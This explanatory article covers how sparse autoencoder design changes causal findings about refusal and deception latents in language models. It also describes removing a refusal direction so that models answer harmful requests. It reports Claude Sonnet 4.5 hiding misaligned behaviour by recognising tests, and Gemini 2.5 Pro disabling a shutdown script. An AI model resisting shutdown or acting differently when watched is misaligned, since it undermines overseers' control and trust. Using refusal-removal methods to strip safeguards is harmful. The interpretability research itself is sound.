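# How the design of a sparse autoencoder changes causal findings about refusal and deception

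## How a sparse autoencoder is built and how it is used to test causes

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small neural network that rewrites a language model's internal activations as a short list of active units. Researchers record the model's activations on a large body of text, train the SAE to rebuild each one from a few of its many thousands of units, and then look at what makes each unit active. Training the SAE does not change the language model. Many units respond to something a person can name, such as a word, a topic or a grammatical construction, which is often not true of the model's own neurons.

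The method belongs to mechanistic interpretability, the study of how a trained network produces its outputs. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) did much to establish the method for language models. The team, at Anthropic, trained SAEs on 8 billion activations from a 512-neuron part of a one-layer model, with dictionaries of 512 to 131,072 units.

Safety researchers have since applied SAEs to chat models to look for units involved in behaviours such as refusing a harmful request or deceiving a user. They switch a unit off, or turn it up, and observe how the model's behaviour changes. If the model stops refusing when a unit is switched off, that unit appears to be part of how the model refuses. But this finding may depend on the SAE used, because another SAE trained on the same model may divide the same activations differently.

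### Activations, directions and superposition

A language model breaks text into tokens, which are words or parts of words, and passes each token through a stack of layers. At every token it keeps a vector, the residual stream, which each layer reads and then adds something to. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, write the vector after layer $\ell$ as a running sum:

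$$h_\ell = h_0 + \sum_{k=1}^{\ell}\left(\text{Attn}_k + \text{MLP}_k\right)$$

Here $h_0$ is the token's starting vector. $\text{Attn}_k$ is the output of the attention part of layer $k$, which moves information between tokens, and $\text{MLP}_k$ is the output of that layer's multilayer perceptron, which transforms information within a single token. An activation, written $x$ from here on, is a token's vector at one layer. In Gemma-2-2B, a small open model from Google used in much of this research, $x$ is a list of 2,304 numbers.

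Researchers usually assume that a concept corresponds to a direction in this space. If $\phi$ is the direction for "French", then the projection $\phi^\top x$ gives roughly how much "French" the activation $x$ contains, and adding a multiple of $\phi$ to $x$ should push the model towards French. Steering experiments and simple linear classifiers support the assumption for many concepts. But some concepts occupy a curved surface or several interacting subspaces, and Barez and colleagues treat the assumption as a useful approximation that holds in some settings.

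Superposition is the further hypothesis that a model represents more concepts than it has dimensions. Their directions then cannot all be perpendicular, so they overlap slightly, but this does little harm because only a few concepts are present at any one token. Superposition would explain why single neurons are hard to interpret. Bricken and colleagues describe one neuron that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. The hypothesis remains unproven for large models, since neurons can respond to unrelated things for other reasons, and methods like SAEs can find interpretable units even where there is no superposition. Bricken and colleagues took no position on whether a model is really composed of such directions or whether the directions are a convenient description after the fact. This matters for causal claims because, if the directions are only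 a convenient description, other sets of directions may describe the model equally well.

### The encoder, the decoder and the loss

An SAE has two halves. The encoder turns the activation $x$ into a vector of non-negative strengths $f(x)$, and the decoder turns those strengths back into an approximation $\hat{x}$:

$$f(x) = \sigma(W_{\text{enc}}\,x + b_{\text{enc}})$$

$$\hat{x} = b_{\text{dec}} + \sum_{i=1}^{M} f_i(x)\, d_i$$

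$W_{\text{enc}}$ is a matrix of learned weights, $b_{\text{enc}}$ and $b_{\text{dec}}$ are learned offsets, and $\sigma$ is the activation function, which determines which units are active. Some versions subtract $b_{\text{dec}}$ from $x$ before encoding. Each of the $M$ units is called a latent. It has an activation strength $f_i(x)$, which changes from token to token, and a decoder vector $d_i$, which stays fixed after training. The full set of decoder vectors is the dictionary, and $M$ is its width. The width is usually several times the number of dimensions in $x$. A common width for Gemma-2-2B is 16,384 latents, about seven for every dimension.

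Many papers use "feature" both for a latent and for the concept it supposedly captures. *Sparse but Wrong* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2026) reserves "latent" for the unit of the SAE and "feature" for the concept. This distinction is worth keeping because the dispute is over whether a given latent matches anything the model uses.

Training adjusts all the weights to make the following loss small over a large sample of activations:

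$$\mathcal{L}(x) = \|x - \hat{x}\|_2^2 + \lambda\, S(f(x))$$

The first term is the reconstruction error, the squared distance between the activation and its rebuilt version. The second is a penalty for using many latents, scaled by the coefficient $\lambda$. Some recipes add a small auxiliary term to revive "dead" latents, which have stopped activating. In OpenAI's *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024) found that up to 90% of latents could die without countermeasures. With countermeasures, 7% of the 16 million latents in their largest SAE were dead.

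This loss does not depend on what the language model does with $x$ afterwards. If two dictionaries rebuild activations equally well with equally few latents, training does not favor either, even if only one has a latent that controls refusal. One advantage, which Bricken and colleagues point out, is that researchers can use a latent's effects on the model's output as an independent check on the latent, because training makes no use of those effects.

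A few numbers describe a trained SAE. L0 is the average number of latents active on one token, and for a single token researchers write it $\|f(x)\|_0$. Raw reconstruction error depends on the scale of the activations, so Gao and colleagues divide it by the error from always guessing the average activation. One minus this ratio is the explained variance:

$$\text{EV} = 1 - \frac{\mathbb{E}\,\|x-\hat{x}\|_2^2}{\mathbb{E}\,\|x-\bar{x}\|_2^2}$$

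An explained variance of 1 means that the SAE reconstructs the activations perfectly, and 0 means that it does no better than predicting the average activation. Explained variance can also show how much part of a dictionary contributes to the reconstruction. Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, mask a chosen set of latents and record how far the explained variance drops. They also feed the masked reconstruction back into the model and record the change in its next-token loss, the standard measure of how badly it predicts text.

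High scores of this kind can overstate how good an SAE is. When Gao and colleagues replaced GPT-4's real activations with the output of their 16-million-latent SAE, the model's predictions fell to the level of a model trained with about 10% of GPT-4's compute. The same SAE scored 98.2% on an older scale, which sets zero at the model's performance with the whole activation deleted. Deleting the residual stream does so much damage that almost any reconstruction scores well by comparison. An SAE can also reconstruct activations well without learning a sensible dictionary. Gao and colleagues note that an infinitely wide SAE with one active latent per token could reconstruct everything perfectly by having a separate latent for every possible activation, but it would reveal no structure.

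### Four activation functions

Common SAEs differ most in the function $\sigma$ and the sparsity penalty paired with it. The input to $\sigma$ is $z = W_{\text{enc}}\,x + b_{\text{enc}}$.

The original recipe uses ReLU, which sets negative values to zero and leaves the rest alone:

$$\text{ReLU}(z_i) = \max(0, z_i), \qquad S(f) = \|f\|_1 = \sum_i f_i$$

The L1 penalty is the sum of all activation strengths, multiplied by a coefficient $\lambda$. Trainers would rather penalise L0, the number of active latents, but that count changes in jumps and provides no useful gradient for training, whereas the sum changes smoothly. The trainer chooses $\lambda$ first and measures the resulting L0 afterwards.

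The L1 penalty causes shrinkage, which means it makes activation strengths too low. Suppose one latent points exactly along an activation of length $m$, and let $f$ be the latent's strength. The loss is $(m - f)^2 + \lambda f$, which is smallest at $f = m - \lambda/2$, so the strength is too low by $\lambda/2$. The penalty can also fall without any fewer latents being active. Halving every activation strength and doubling the length of every decoder vector halves the penalty and leaves the reconstruction unchanged. Training usually prevents this by fixing the length of every decoder vector at 1.

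Rajamanoharan, Lieberum and colleagues (2024), in *Jumping Ahead*, proposed JumpReLU as a remedy for shrinkage. Each latent gets its own learned threshold $\theta_i$:

$$\text{JumpReLU}_{\theta}(z_i) = \begin{cases} z_i & \text{if } z_i > \theta_i \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases} \qquad S(f) = \|f\|_0$$

Rajamanoharan and colleagues consider a latent whose input $z_i$ is high when the concept is present and low, though sometimes still above zero, when it is absent. A ReLU passes those low positive values, producing false positives. Lowering the offset $b_{\text{enc}}$ removes them but also reduces the latent's activation when the concept is present. A threshold removes the low values and leaves the high ones unchanged. The sparsity penalty now depends on the number of active latents. A small change in a threshold usually leaves that number unchanged, so they train the thresholds with a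 smoothed substitute for the gradient.

The trainer still controls L0 only indirectly, through $\lambda$, and the $\lambda$ needed for a given L0 differs from model to model. In *BatchTopK Sparse Autoencoders*, Bussmann, Leask and Nanda (2024) used coefficients of 0.004, 0.0018 and 0.0008 on GPT-2 Small, an early OpenAI model, to get about 16, 32 and 64 active latents. On Gemma-2-2B, they used 0.02, 0.005 and 0.001 for the same targets.

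TopK, which Gao and colleagues brought to large language models, drops the charge altogether. It keeps the $k$ largest values on each token and sets the others to zero:

$$\text{TopK}(z)_i = \begin{cases} z_i & \text{if } z_i \text{ is among the } k \text{ largest entries of } z \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

The trainer chooses $k$ and so fixes L0 in advance. Nothing in the loss pushes strengths down, so there is no shrinkage. The drawback is that a comma gets as many latents as a difficult technical term.

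BatchTopK loosens this. For a batch of $n$ tokens it pools all the values and keeps the $n \times k$ largest, wherever they fall. The average is still $k$, but one token may use far more than another. In Bussmann and colleagues' experiments some tokens used a single latent and others more than 80. During training, then, whether a latent comes on depends partly on which other texts are in the batch. To remove that dependence afterwards, they replace the rule with one global threshold $\theta$, the average over many batches of the smallest value that survived:

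$$\theta = \mathbb{E}\left[\min\{\, z_{i,j} : z_{i,j} > 0 \,\}\right]$$

A BatchTopK SAE in use is therefore a JumpReLU SAE with the same threshold for every latent.

Most safety studies use a downloaded SAE family instead of newly trained SAEs. A family is a set of SAEs that one team trained by one recipe and released together. Cho, Wu and colleagues (2026) used examples of all four types, at the widths in the table, in *Are Single-Token Sparse Autoencoder Features Causally Necessary?*

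| Activation function | What stays on | What the trainer sets | Example family |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU with L1 penalty | every positive value | $\lambda$; L0 follows from it | res-jb for GPT-2 Small, width 24,576 |
| JumpReLU | values above a learned threshold for each latent | $\lambda$; L0 follows from it | Gemma Scope for Google's Gemma models, width 16,384 |
| TopK | the $k$ largest on each token | $k$, the exact number | Llama Scope for Meta's Llama-3.1-8B, width 32,768 |
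| BatchTopK | the $n \times k$ largest in a batch of $n$ tokens | $k$, the average number | community SAEs for Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-3-1B |

These families often differ in base model, width, training text and sparsity as well as activation function, so comparing two families' results is not enough to identify what caused a difference between them. Loading a family correctly also takes care. *When Are Sparse Feature Interventions Actually Localized?* (Luo, Liang and Xuan, 2026) reports that the software library used in the study did not automatically apply Llama Scope's thresholds or its rescaling of activations. The researchers had to write those steps by hand, and leaving out any of them gave degenerate latent activations.

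### From a latent to a causal claim

To claim that a latent causes a behaviour, researchers first need a candidate. They may read the texts on which each latent is most active, or compare decoder vectors with a direction that they already have. Luo and colleagues take the second route for refusal, ranking latents by the cosine between each decoder vector and a refusal direction. (The cosine is 1 when two vectors point the same way and 0 when they are perpendicular.)

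Then comes the intervention. Ablation removes what the latent contributes to the activation:

$$x' = x - f_i(x)\, d_i$$

Steering adds a multiple of the decoder vector, with a strength $\alpha$ that the researcher chooses:

$$x' = x + \alpha\, d_i$$

The model then continues from $x'$ instead of $x$. Both formulas start from the true activation, so they keep whatever the SAE failed to reconstruct. An experimenter who instead passes on the reconstruction $\hat{x}$ with one latent set to zero also removes the reconstruction error. To separate the two effects, the experimenter has to compare the result with a run that uses the unmodified $\hat{x}$.

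Ablation tests whether a latent is necessary for a behaviour, meaning that the behaviour disappears when the latent is removed. Steering tests whether the latent is sufficient, meaning that it can produce the behaviour without the other usual causes. Neither property implies the other. For example, a light that either of two switches can turn on has two sufficient causes and no necessary one. Barez and colleagues therefore read a behaviour that survives ablation as a sign that the model can express the concept in a redundant way, in which case the latent may still help cause the behaviour. They also require specificity, meaning that the change in behaviour should match the supposed concept and not extend to other concepts.

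Steering is a loose test of whether a component is sufficient to produce a behaviour. In the strict version, the experimenter runs the model on an input that lacks the relevant content, copies in the component's activation from a run on an input that has it, and checks whether the behaviour appears. In steering, the experimenter adds as much of a vector as is needed to produce the behaviour, which may be far more than the model ever produces by itself.

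Cho and colleagues tested a case where the right answer is known beforehand. They picked latents whose decoder vectors lie unusually close to the model's own vector for a single word, set each latent to zero, and measured the change in the model's logit for that word (its raw score before conversion to a probability). The logit fell by a statistically significant amount in 178 of 208 combinations of layer and SAE. The average fall ranged from 0.52 for numbers and digits to 0.06 for content nouns, and only 13% of the noun latents shifted the logit by more than 0.1. A statistically significant drop in a score is a much weaker finding than the disappearance of a behaviour, although researchers may call both "necessity".

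Refusal and deception have no such answer key, so tests of them depend more on controls and on how the experimenter scores the output. Removing any large part of an activation is likely to disturb a model, so an effect on refusal means little unless a comparable removal of random latents fails to produce it. Luo and colleagues include this control, and they count a response as a successful jailbreak only if it is both unsafe and coherent, because heavy ablation can produce broken text that an automated judge labels unsafe. Researchers can also compare the latents with a dense direction, which is computed straight from the activations without a dictionary, but the result then depends on which dense baseline they choose. Controls of either kind are often missing. Barez and colleagues list the lack of comparison with random activations, single neurons and behavioural methods among the field's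 unresolved problems.

### The refusal direction

The best-known dense direction comes from Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, and most later work on refusal latents measures itself against it. They used no SAE. They ran each of 13 open chat models, of 1.8 to 72 billion parameters, on 128 harmful and 128 harmless instructions. At each layer, and at each token position between the end of the instruction and the start of the reply, they averaged the activations over each group and took the difference:

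$$r = \bar{x}_{\text{harmful}} - \bar{x}_{\text{harmless}}$$

This gave many candidate vectors for each model. On a separate validation set, they kept the one that best suppressed refusal when removed and induced refusal when added, while changing the model's other behaviour as little as possible.

Their steering step adds $r$ to the activations at the layer it came from. Their ablation step takes the unit vector $\hat{r}$ along $r$ and removes the component of every activation along it, at all layers and all token positions:

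$$x' = x - (\hat{r}^\top x)\,\hat{r}$$

Models that had refused nearly all of 100 harmful requests refused far fewer of them and gave unsafe answers once the direction was removed. Adding the direction made them refuse harmless requests as well. Gemma 7B, for instance, refused to list the health benefits of yoga on the grounds that such information could be dangerous. Arditi and colleagues concluded that the direction is necessary and sufficient for refusal.

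The effect was stronger under some conditions than others. With the same removal built permanently into the weights, Qwen 7B complied with 79.2% of the harmful requests in a standard test set, up from 7.0% before the change. Llama-2 7B, with the removal built in, complied with 22.6% when it ran with its default system prompt (the standing instructions that precede a conversation) and 79.9% without that prompt.

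Later papers are more careful about what such interventions establish. *Refusal in LLMs is an Affine Function* (2024) accepts that the projection removes all linearly readable information about the concept, but notes that the model may not function properly with the altered activation. Hermes Eagle RWKV v5, a model with a different architecture, produced nonsense after the projection. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) uses the same two operations to test whether a direction is relevant to refusal, without inferring that the direction mediates refusal. This reading seems safer because a vector that controls a behaviour need not be the only one that does, a point Barez and colleagues also make using refusal as their example.

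Papers use the word "ablation" both for this projection and for switching off a latent, and the two operations can give different results. Switching off latent $i$ subtracts $f_i(x)\,d_i$. Projecting out its direction subtracts $(d_i^\top x)\,d_i$. For decoder vectors of length 1, leaving aside the offset and the reconstruction error, the two amounts are related by

$$d_i^\top x = f_i(x) + \sum_{j \neq i} f_j(x)\, d_i^\top d_j$$

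The projection therefore also removes whatever the other latents contribute along $d_i$. If all the decoder vectors were perpendicular, the sum would be zero and the two operations would give the same result, but a dictionary with more vectors than dimensions can't have all its vectors perpendicular. When a latent is already off, switching it off does nothing, while projecting out its direction can still change the activation. Arditi and colleagues also intervene at every layer, whereas a typical SAE experiment intervenes at one, so later layers can write the same information back.

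### Two dictionaries for one activation

The choice of dictionary can change a causal finding even when the model stays the same. Suppose activations have only two coordinates, and the model refuses whenever the first coordinate is greater than 1. If a harmful request produces the activation $(4, 1)$, the model refuses.

Dictionary A has latents A1 and A2, with decoder vectors $(1, 0)$ and $(0, 1)$. It rebuilds the activation with strengths 4 and 1:

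$$4\,(1, 0) + 1\,(0, 1) = (4, 1)$$

Dictionary B has latents B1 and B2, with decoder vectors $(0.8, 0.6)$ and $(0.8, -0.6)$, which also have length 1. It rebuilds the activation with strengths 10/3 and 5/3:

$$\tfrac{10}{3}\,(0.8, 0.6) + \tfrac{5}{3}\,(0.8, -0.6) = (4, 1)$$

An ordinary encoder can compute these strengths. For B it needs the weights $(0.625, 0.833)$ and $(0.625, -0.833)$, to three decimals, and no offset. On this input both dictionaries have zero reconstruction error. Both have two active latents, so L0 is 2 for each, and the strengths sum to 5 in each case, so the L1 penalty is the same too. The training loss is equal whether the sparsity charge counts latents or adds up their strengths, and TopK with $k = 2$ would accept either dictionary. The interventions give different answers:

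| Intervention | Activation afterwards | Does the model refuse? |
|---|---|---|
| none | (4, 1) | yes |
| switch off A1 | (0, 1) | no |
| switch off A2 | (4, 0) | yes |
| switch off B1 | (1.33, −1) | yes |
| switch off B2 | (2.67, 2) | yes |
| switch off B1 and B2 | (0, 0) | no |
| project out the direction of B1 | (0.96, −1.28) | no |
| project out the direction of B2 | (1.92, 2.56) | yes |

A researcher using dictionary A would report a refusal latent, A1, because removing it stops the model from refusing. A researcher using dictionary B would remove B1 and B2 one at a time, find that the model still refuses, and might report that no single latent is responsible. Both would be describing their experiments correctly, but the model's refusal rule depends on one coordinate in both cases. The latents in B appear redundant because the dictionary splits that coordinate between them.

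The two kinds of ablation also give different results for B1. Switching B1 off leaves the first coordinate at 1.33, above the threshold. Projecting its direction out also removes the part of B2 that lies along B1, so the first coordinate falls to 0.96, just below the threshold. A researcher who used projection would conclude that B1 is necessary for refusal.

Steering makes the dictionaries look more alike. Suppose a harmless request has activation $(0, 1)$, and the model answers it. Adding twice the decoder vector of A1 gives $(2, 1)$, adding twice that of B1 gives $(1.6, 2.2)$, and adding twice that of B2 gives $(1.6, -0.2)$. The model refuses in all three cases. B1 and B2 therefore each pass this test of sufficiency but fail the test of necessity, while A1 passes both. A study that only steered would find one refusal latent in A and two in B.

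The dense direction does not depend on the dictionary. With $(4, 1)$ as the harmful average and $(0, 1)$ as the harmless one, the method of Arditi and colleagues gives $r = (4, 0)$. Projecting $r$ out of the harmful average leaves $(0, 1)$, which ends refusal. The cosine with $r$ is 1 for A1 and 0.8 for both B1 and B2, so a search by cosine would find both of B's latents, and ablating them together would give the same result as ablating A1. In this example, switching dictionaries changes the conclusion about a single latent but not about a group of latents. Some real dictionaries do worse than B because they contain no latent close to the refusal direction.

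Other inputs can break the tie between A and B. Dictionary A rebuilds the harmless activation $(0, 1)$ with one latent. Dictionary B cannot rebuild it exactly, because that would take a negative strength, so training text with many such activations favours A. An activation of $(4, 3)$ favours B, which needs only B1 at strength 5, while A needs both of its latents, at strengths that sum to 7. If most of the training text produced activations along $(4, 3)$ and $(4, -3)$, B would have the lower training loss. The resulting SAE would then have no single refusal latent, even though the first coordinate alone still determines whether the model refuses.

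## Three views of what a feature-level safety finding shows

Researchers disagree about what a case like dictionary B means. Some think a model has real underlying concepts that a well-trained SAE finds, so B must come from a fault in training (the recovery view). Others see A and B as two usable ways of dividing up the same activations, and would treat a finding from either as true only of that dictionary until someone repeats it with others (the decomposition view). A third group wants safety work not to depend on the answer, either by using tools that need no learned dictionary or by judging every tool by how well it performs a task that matters (the independence view). The positions overlap, and some researchers have moved from one to another.

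### The recovery view

The recovery view is the oldest of the three and gave SAE research much of its ambition. Paulo and Belrose (2025) argue against it in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*. They trace it to earlier researchers' written hopes that SAEs could "identify and enumerate over all features in a model" and that such a list might let someone check that a model will never lie. A complete list would support negative conclusions. If a dictionary holds every concept the model has, and no latent for deception is active while the model answers, the model is probably not deceiving anyone in that answer. A dictionary with gaps can't support this inference.

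*Scaling Monosemanticity* (2024), by Templeton and colleagues at Anthropic, made the hope look more practical. They trained SAEs with up to 34 million latents on Claude 3 Sonnet, a commercial model, and reported latents related to deception, flattery and dangerous content. Turning up some of these latents changed what the model wrote. The researchers did not claim to have found every concept in the model, and they warned against concluding much from the existence of such latents alone.

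The strongest version of this view includes an explanation of why today's SAEs give different results. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso provide the clearest example. They argue that L0, which trainers usually treat as a free choice, has a correct value for a given model and body of text, and that an SAE trained at the wrong value mixes concepts that the model keeps separate. If they are right, two SAEs with different L0 may give different results about refusal simply because at least one of them was trained at the wrong value.

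Other faults have known mechanisms too. In feature absorption, a latent for "starts with the letter L" fails to activate on "lion" because a more specific latent for that word also represents its first letter. Ablating the general latent then has no effect on "lion", and a researcher might wrongly report that the model doesn't use the first letter there. Some of these faults look fixable. *Negative Results for SAEs on Downstream Tasks* (2025), by Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind, is mostly discouraging, but it credits Matryoshka SAEs, which train nested dictionaries of several sizes together, with substantial progress on absorption.

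The recovery view therefore predicts that dictionaries will converge as training improves. A refusal latent found with one seed or activation function should also appear with another, in nearly the same direction, and ablating either one should have nearly the same effect. If two dictionaries still disagree, researchers should be able to find and fix the fault in one of them.

Synthetic data allow a direct test of recovery because the experimenters know the true features. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, three of four leading SAE architectures recovered only 7–9% of the true features while explaining about 71% of the variance. Someone who holds the recovery view can conclude that those SAEs are poor, but can no longer infer that an SAE is good because it reconstructs activations well, which is the most common reason for thinking so.

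The word "real" is also ambiguous, since a real concept could be a component of the activations or something that later layers use. These two definitions cover different concepts when the training text favours dictionary B. A causal finding about refusal concerns what later layers use, whereas training an SAE to reconstruct activations is meant to find their components.

### The decomposition view

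Paulo and Belrose trained SAEs that differed only in their random seed and found that two runs shared only 30% of their latents in the largest model they tested. They conclude that an SAE gives a "pragmatically useful decomposition of activation space", not a list of the features the model truly uses.

Paulo and Belrose attribute the differences between runs partly to the SAE's training loss, which is not convex, so training can settle in many different places where no small change to the weights lowers the loss. This alone would not rule out recovery, because these solutions might all have been nearly the same, and Paulo and Belrose say that one might have expected more overlap than they found. The stronger evidence against recovery is that many of the latents without a counterpart in the other run were still easy to interpret. This means that each run lacks some meaningful latents, usually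 with other meaningful ones in their place.

Another part concerns how finely a dictionary divides concepts. In *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) argue that SAEs do not find a unique and complete list of concepts that cannot be broken down further, partly because a second SAE, trained on the decoder vectors of the first, can often split a latent into parts with their own meanings. They advise researchers either to look for such units with other methods or to choose an SAE size that suits the task. Paulo and Belrose similarly describe the search for features as dividing activations into useful categories, which researchers can divide further. They also raise the possibility that some concepts do not lie along straight directions, in which case SAEs trained from different seeds might learn different linear approximations of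 the same curved structure.

On this view, a careful report of a refusal experiment would name the SAE with its seed, width and L0, and claim only that ablating a given latent of that SAE ended refusal on a given set of prompts. Whether the model itself has a refusal concept there remains open until other dictionaries give the same result. If this view is right, results about single latents will often change with the dictionary, even when neither dictionary is worse, and further training won't remove the disagreement. Paulo and Belrose found that larger SAEs agreed less across seeds, which fits this prediction, but they also found that longer training raised agreement, which fits the recovery view. Results about a group of latents should hold more often when the dictionary changes, as the result of removing B1 and B2 together did.

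In *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation*, Lee, Liu and colleagues (2026) call this problem underdetermination. Several distinct features can each appear to influence a behaviour, with no principled way to tell which is the true cause. They ask that a causal claim meant for fixing a model identify a stable causal unit, predict what an intervention will do, and state in advance what would count as failure.

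Their standard helps with a weakness of the decomposition view, which lets a researcher whose finding fails on a second SAE reply that it was only meant to hold for the first. No result could then count against the finding. Researchers can't give that reply if they have said beforehand which other SAEs should show the effect and roughly how large it should be. But repeating a finding across SAEs has limits. If most SAEs in use have too low an L0, as Chanin and Garriga-Alonso argue, several could yield the same refusal latent because they share that fault. Agreement is stronger evidence when the SAEs differ in the respects most likely to cause error.

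### The independence view at Google DeepMind

Researchers give two different arguments for moving away from dictionaries. One is that SAEs have mostly failed to beat simpler tools at practical tasks. The other is that a model's own neurons can be interpreted after all, so nobody needs to train a second network to explain them.

Smith and colleagues on Google DeepMind's interpretability team made the practical argument, starting from an experiment they expected to favour SAEs. To detect harmful intent in prompts to Gemma 2 9B, they compared a linear probe, a simple classifier that reads the whole activation, with classifiers that read only a few SAE latents. They reasoned that the SAE classifiers, having fewer inputs, should be less likely to learn coincidental patterns in the training data and so should work better on unfamiliar prompts. They trained on 4,046 prompts and tested on 3,850 from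 other sources. Some of the test prompts contained jailbreaks absent from the training set, and others only looked harmful, such as a request for synonyms of the key words in a dangerous text.

The linear probe was nearly perfect, even on the unfamiliar prompts. A single latent could not fit the training examples. About 20 latents together fit them and did well on new prompts of the same kind, but did distinctly worse than the probe on the unfamiliar prompts. Further SAE training on chat data closed only about half of that gap.

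Smith and colleagues suggest, among other explanations, that the model may not represent harmful intent as one basic concept, in which case the SAE is working as intended and the probe is detecting a mixture of many concepts. They also suggest that the model may have the concept but the SAE failed to learn it. The recovery view is compatible with either explanation, so the result does not settle whether models have real concepts, and Smith and colleagues say they are unsure that models do. The result is a reason to use the probe for catching harmful prompts. It is weaker evidence about refusal, because a prompt is still labelled "harmful" when a jailbreak gets the model to comply, and a classifier can detect a property that plays no part in causing the model's behaviour.

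Smith and colleagues did not think this experiment alone justified a change of direction. They also considered other groups' failures with SAEs in unlearning, steering and other kinds of probing. For example, *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues, 2025) had found that simple baselines could match SAEs at spotting spurious correlations and poor-quality data, two tasks at which SAEs had looked promising. The team lowered the priority of SAE research for the time being, but kept SAEs as a tool and said they could imagine returning to the subject.

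In December 2025 the team extended this reasoning to all of its work. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, Nanda, Engels and colleagues (2025) said they were moving away from reverse-engineering whole networks and towards problems directly relevant to the safe arrival of artificial general intelligence. They measure progress by proxy tasks, which are objective tasks on today's models that stand in for goals researchers can't yet study directly. They regret having judged SAEs in 2024 by the trade-off between reconstruction and sparsity, because it was never clear what a smaller but non-zero error meant for any practical use.

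They cite Anthropic's tests of Claude Sonnet 4.5, which found no misaligned behaviour only because the model had become much better at recognising tests. When Anthropic's researchers subtracted a steering vector for this recognition, the rate of misaligned behaviour rose to about 8%. SAEs did not beat the plain steering vector at this task.

One of their own studies went further and used no activations. Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes disabled a script that would have shut it down before it had finished a set of maths problems. The researchers read its written reasoning, guessed that it was confused about which instruction took priority, and added to the prompt that shutdown came first. The model then complied every time. The experiment identified a cause by changing it, as an SAE ablation aims to do.

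Nanda and colleagues would welcome any complicated method that demonstrably does better on a good proxy task, and they do not call ambitious reverse-engineering useless or ask others to stop. They still regard SAEs as powerful for finding things nobody was looking for, but they recommend that researchers who already know what they want to study collect examples of it instead. They also warn that a proxy can mislead. For example, a lie detector that reacts only to explicit thoughts such as "I should lie now" would do very well on a benchmark but miss real strategic deception.

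### Neurons, and the change of priorities at Anthropic

The argument from neurons comes mainly from Goodfire, an interpretability company. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (October 2026), Cammarata argues that researchers turned to SAEs because they misread their early evidence for superposition. Cammarata helped find the best-known example, in which an image model seemed to spread a car concept over unrelated dog neurons, but now calls it an error because no later neuron uses that combination. Cammarata estimates from preliminary audits of the language model Qwen3-32B that roughly 90% of neuron poles (a neuron's positive and negative activations, taken separately) have one main function. About 7% have two related functions, and 2–4% remain unexplained.

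Cammarata calls the essay a working hypothesis and notes that these percentages change with the cut-off for weak activations and with what counts as a single job. The essay is in some ways closer to the recovery view than to Google DeepMind's position, because Cammarata believes networks have real, legible parts and objects only to learning a substitute for them.

Later work supports part of this. Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, used short written descriptions of neurons to predict with 95% accuracy whether a neuron would fire in a given passage as opposed to random text. They accept that some neurons have several unrelated meanings. In a reply, *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, the pseudonymous researcher inneratom-ai (2026) reports that across 23 open models, larger models needed a smaller share of their neurons on each token but a larger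 number of them. The largest Gemma 3 model needed about twenty times as many as the smallest. An account of what happens on one token would therefore grow longer as models grow, even if every neuron in it were readable.

Using readable neurons doesn't settle causal questions either. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) found that a neuron contributes two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled, but they usually had to change many neurons to make a model get a fact wrong. If refusal works the same way, researchers who switch off one neuron at a time may find no effect, like the researcher who removes B1 and B2 separately.

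Anthropic, where much of the work on SAEs began, announced its own change on 3 December 2026. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) writes that the team used to aim to understand models fully by decomposing them into interpretable components. It now gives more weight to research likely to help safety work immediately or within 6 to 18 months, and to new ways of describing what models do at other levels of abstraction. The reasons include a growing need to investigate incidents of unwanted behaviour and a concern that models do more of their thinking without writing it down. A complete account of a model's mechanisms has also proven difficult to produce, while methods that translate activations into text have advanced enough to support monitors that Anthropic runs in production, though Lindsey does not consider them reliable enough to be a main line of defence. These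 reasons concern what to work on next, and an urgent need for results is not evidence about whether models have real underlying concepts.

Text descriptions of activations also have the problem of depending on learned tools. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, train one copy of a model to describe an activation in words and another copy to rebuild the activation from the description. In an audit of Claude Opus 4.6, these descriptions helped Anthropic notice cases where the model believed it was being evaluated but its output did not mention this. But the training, like that of an SAE, rewards good reconstruction and does not directly reward faithful descriptions. A second training run might well produce a different description of the same activation.

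On the independence view, changing the dictionary should not affect a sound safety conclusion, because the conclusion never depended on a dictionary. But such a conclusion still depends on other choices. A dense refusal direction depends on the prompts used to compute the two averages and on the rule for choosing among candidate vectors. A neuron's meaning depends on the text researchers use to study it. Lee and colleagues imagine a translation model trained on text in which every doctor is a man and every man is a doctor. A neuron that causes the model to choose the masculine article in Spanish might then stand for "doctor" or for "male", and no example from that text could show which.

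### Where the views part

Four questions divide the three views, and experiments can address all of them.

| Question | Recovery view | Decomposition view | Independence view |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do the same latents return in a new dictionary? | Yes, once training is good enough | Only some of them | It matters little if the task result holds |
| Does a latent keep its causal role? | Yes, in well-trained SAEs | Often not, though groups of latents may | Better to test dense directions or neurons |
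| Does better training remove the disagreement? | Yes | No, several good solutions remain | Worth pursuing only if it improves a task |
| Does the sparse basis add anything? | Yes, potentially a full list of concepts | Yes, one useful description | Mainly for discovery |

Whether two dictionaries contain the same latents does not determine whether ablating those latents has the same effect. Dictionaries A and B have no latent in common, yet ablating B1 and B2 together has the same effect as ablating A1. Ablating two latents with identical decoder vectors can also have different effects if their encoders activate on different prompts. Suppose that a copy of dictionary A has the same decoder vectors but a JumpReLU threshold of 5 on A1. The harmful request $(4, 1)$ no longer activates A1, so ablating A1 changes nothing and the model still refuses. A researcher who compared only the decoder vectors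 would conclude that A1 was the same latent in both dictionaries and miss the change in its causal role.

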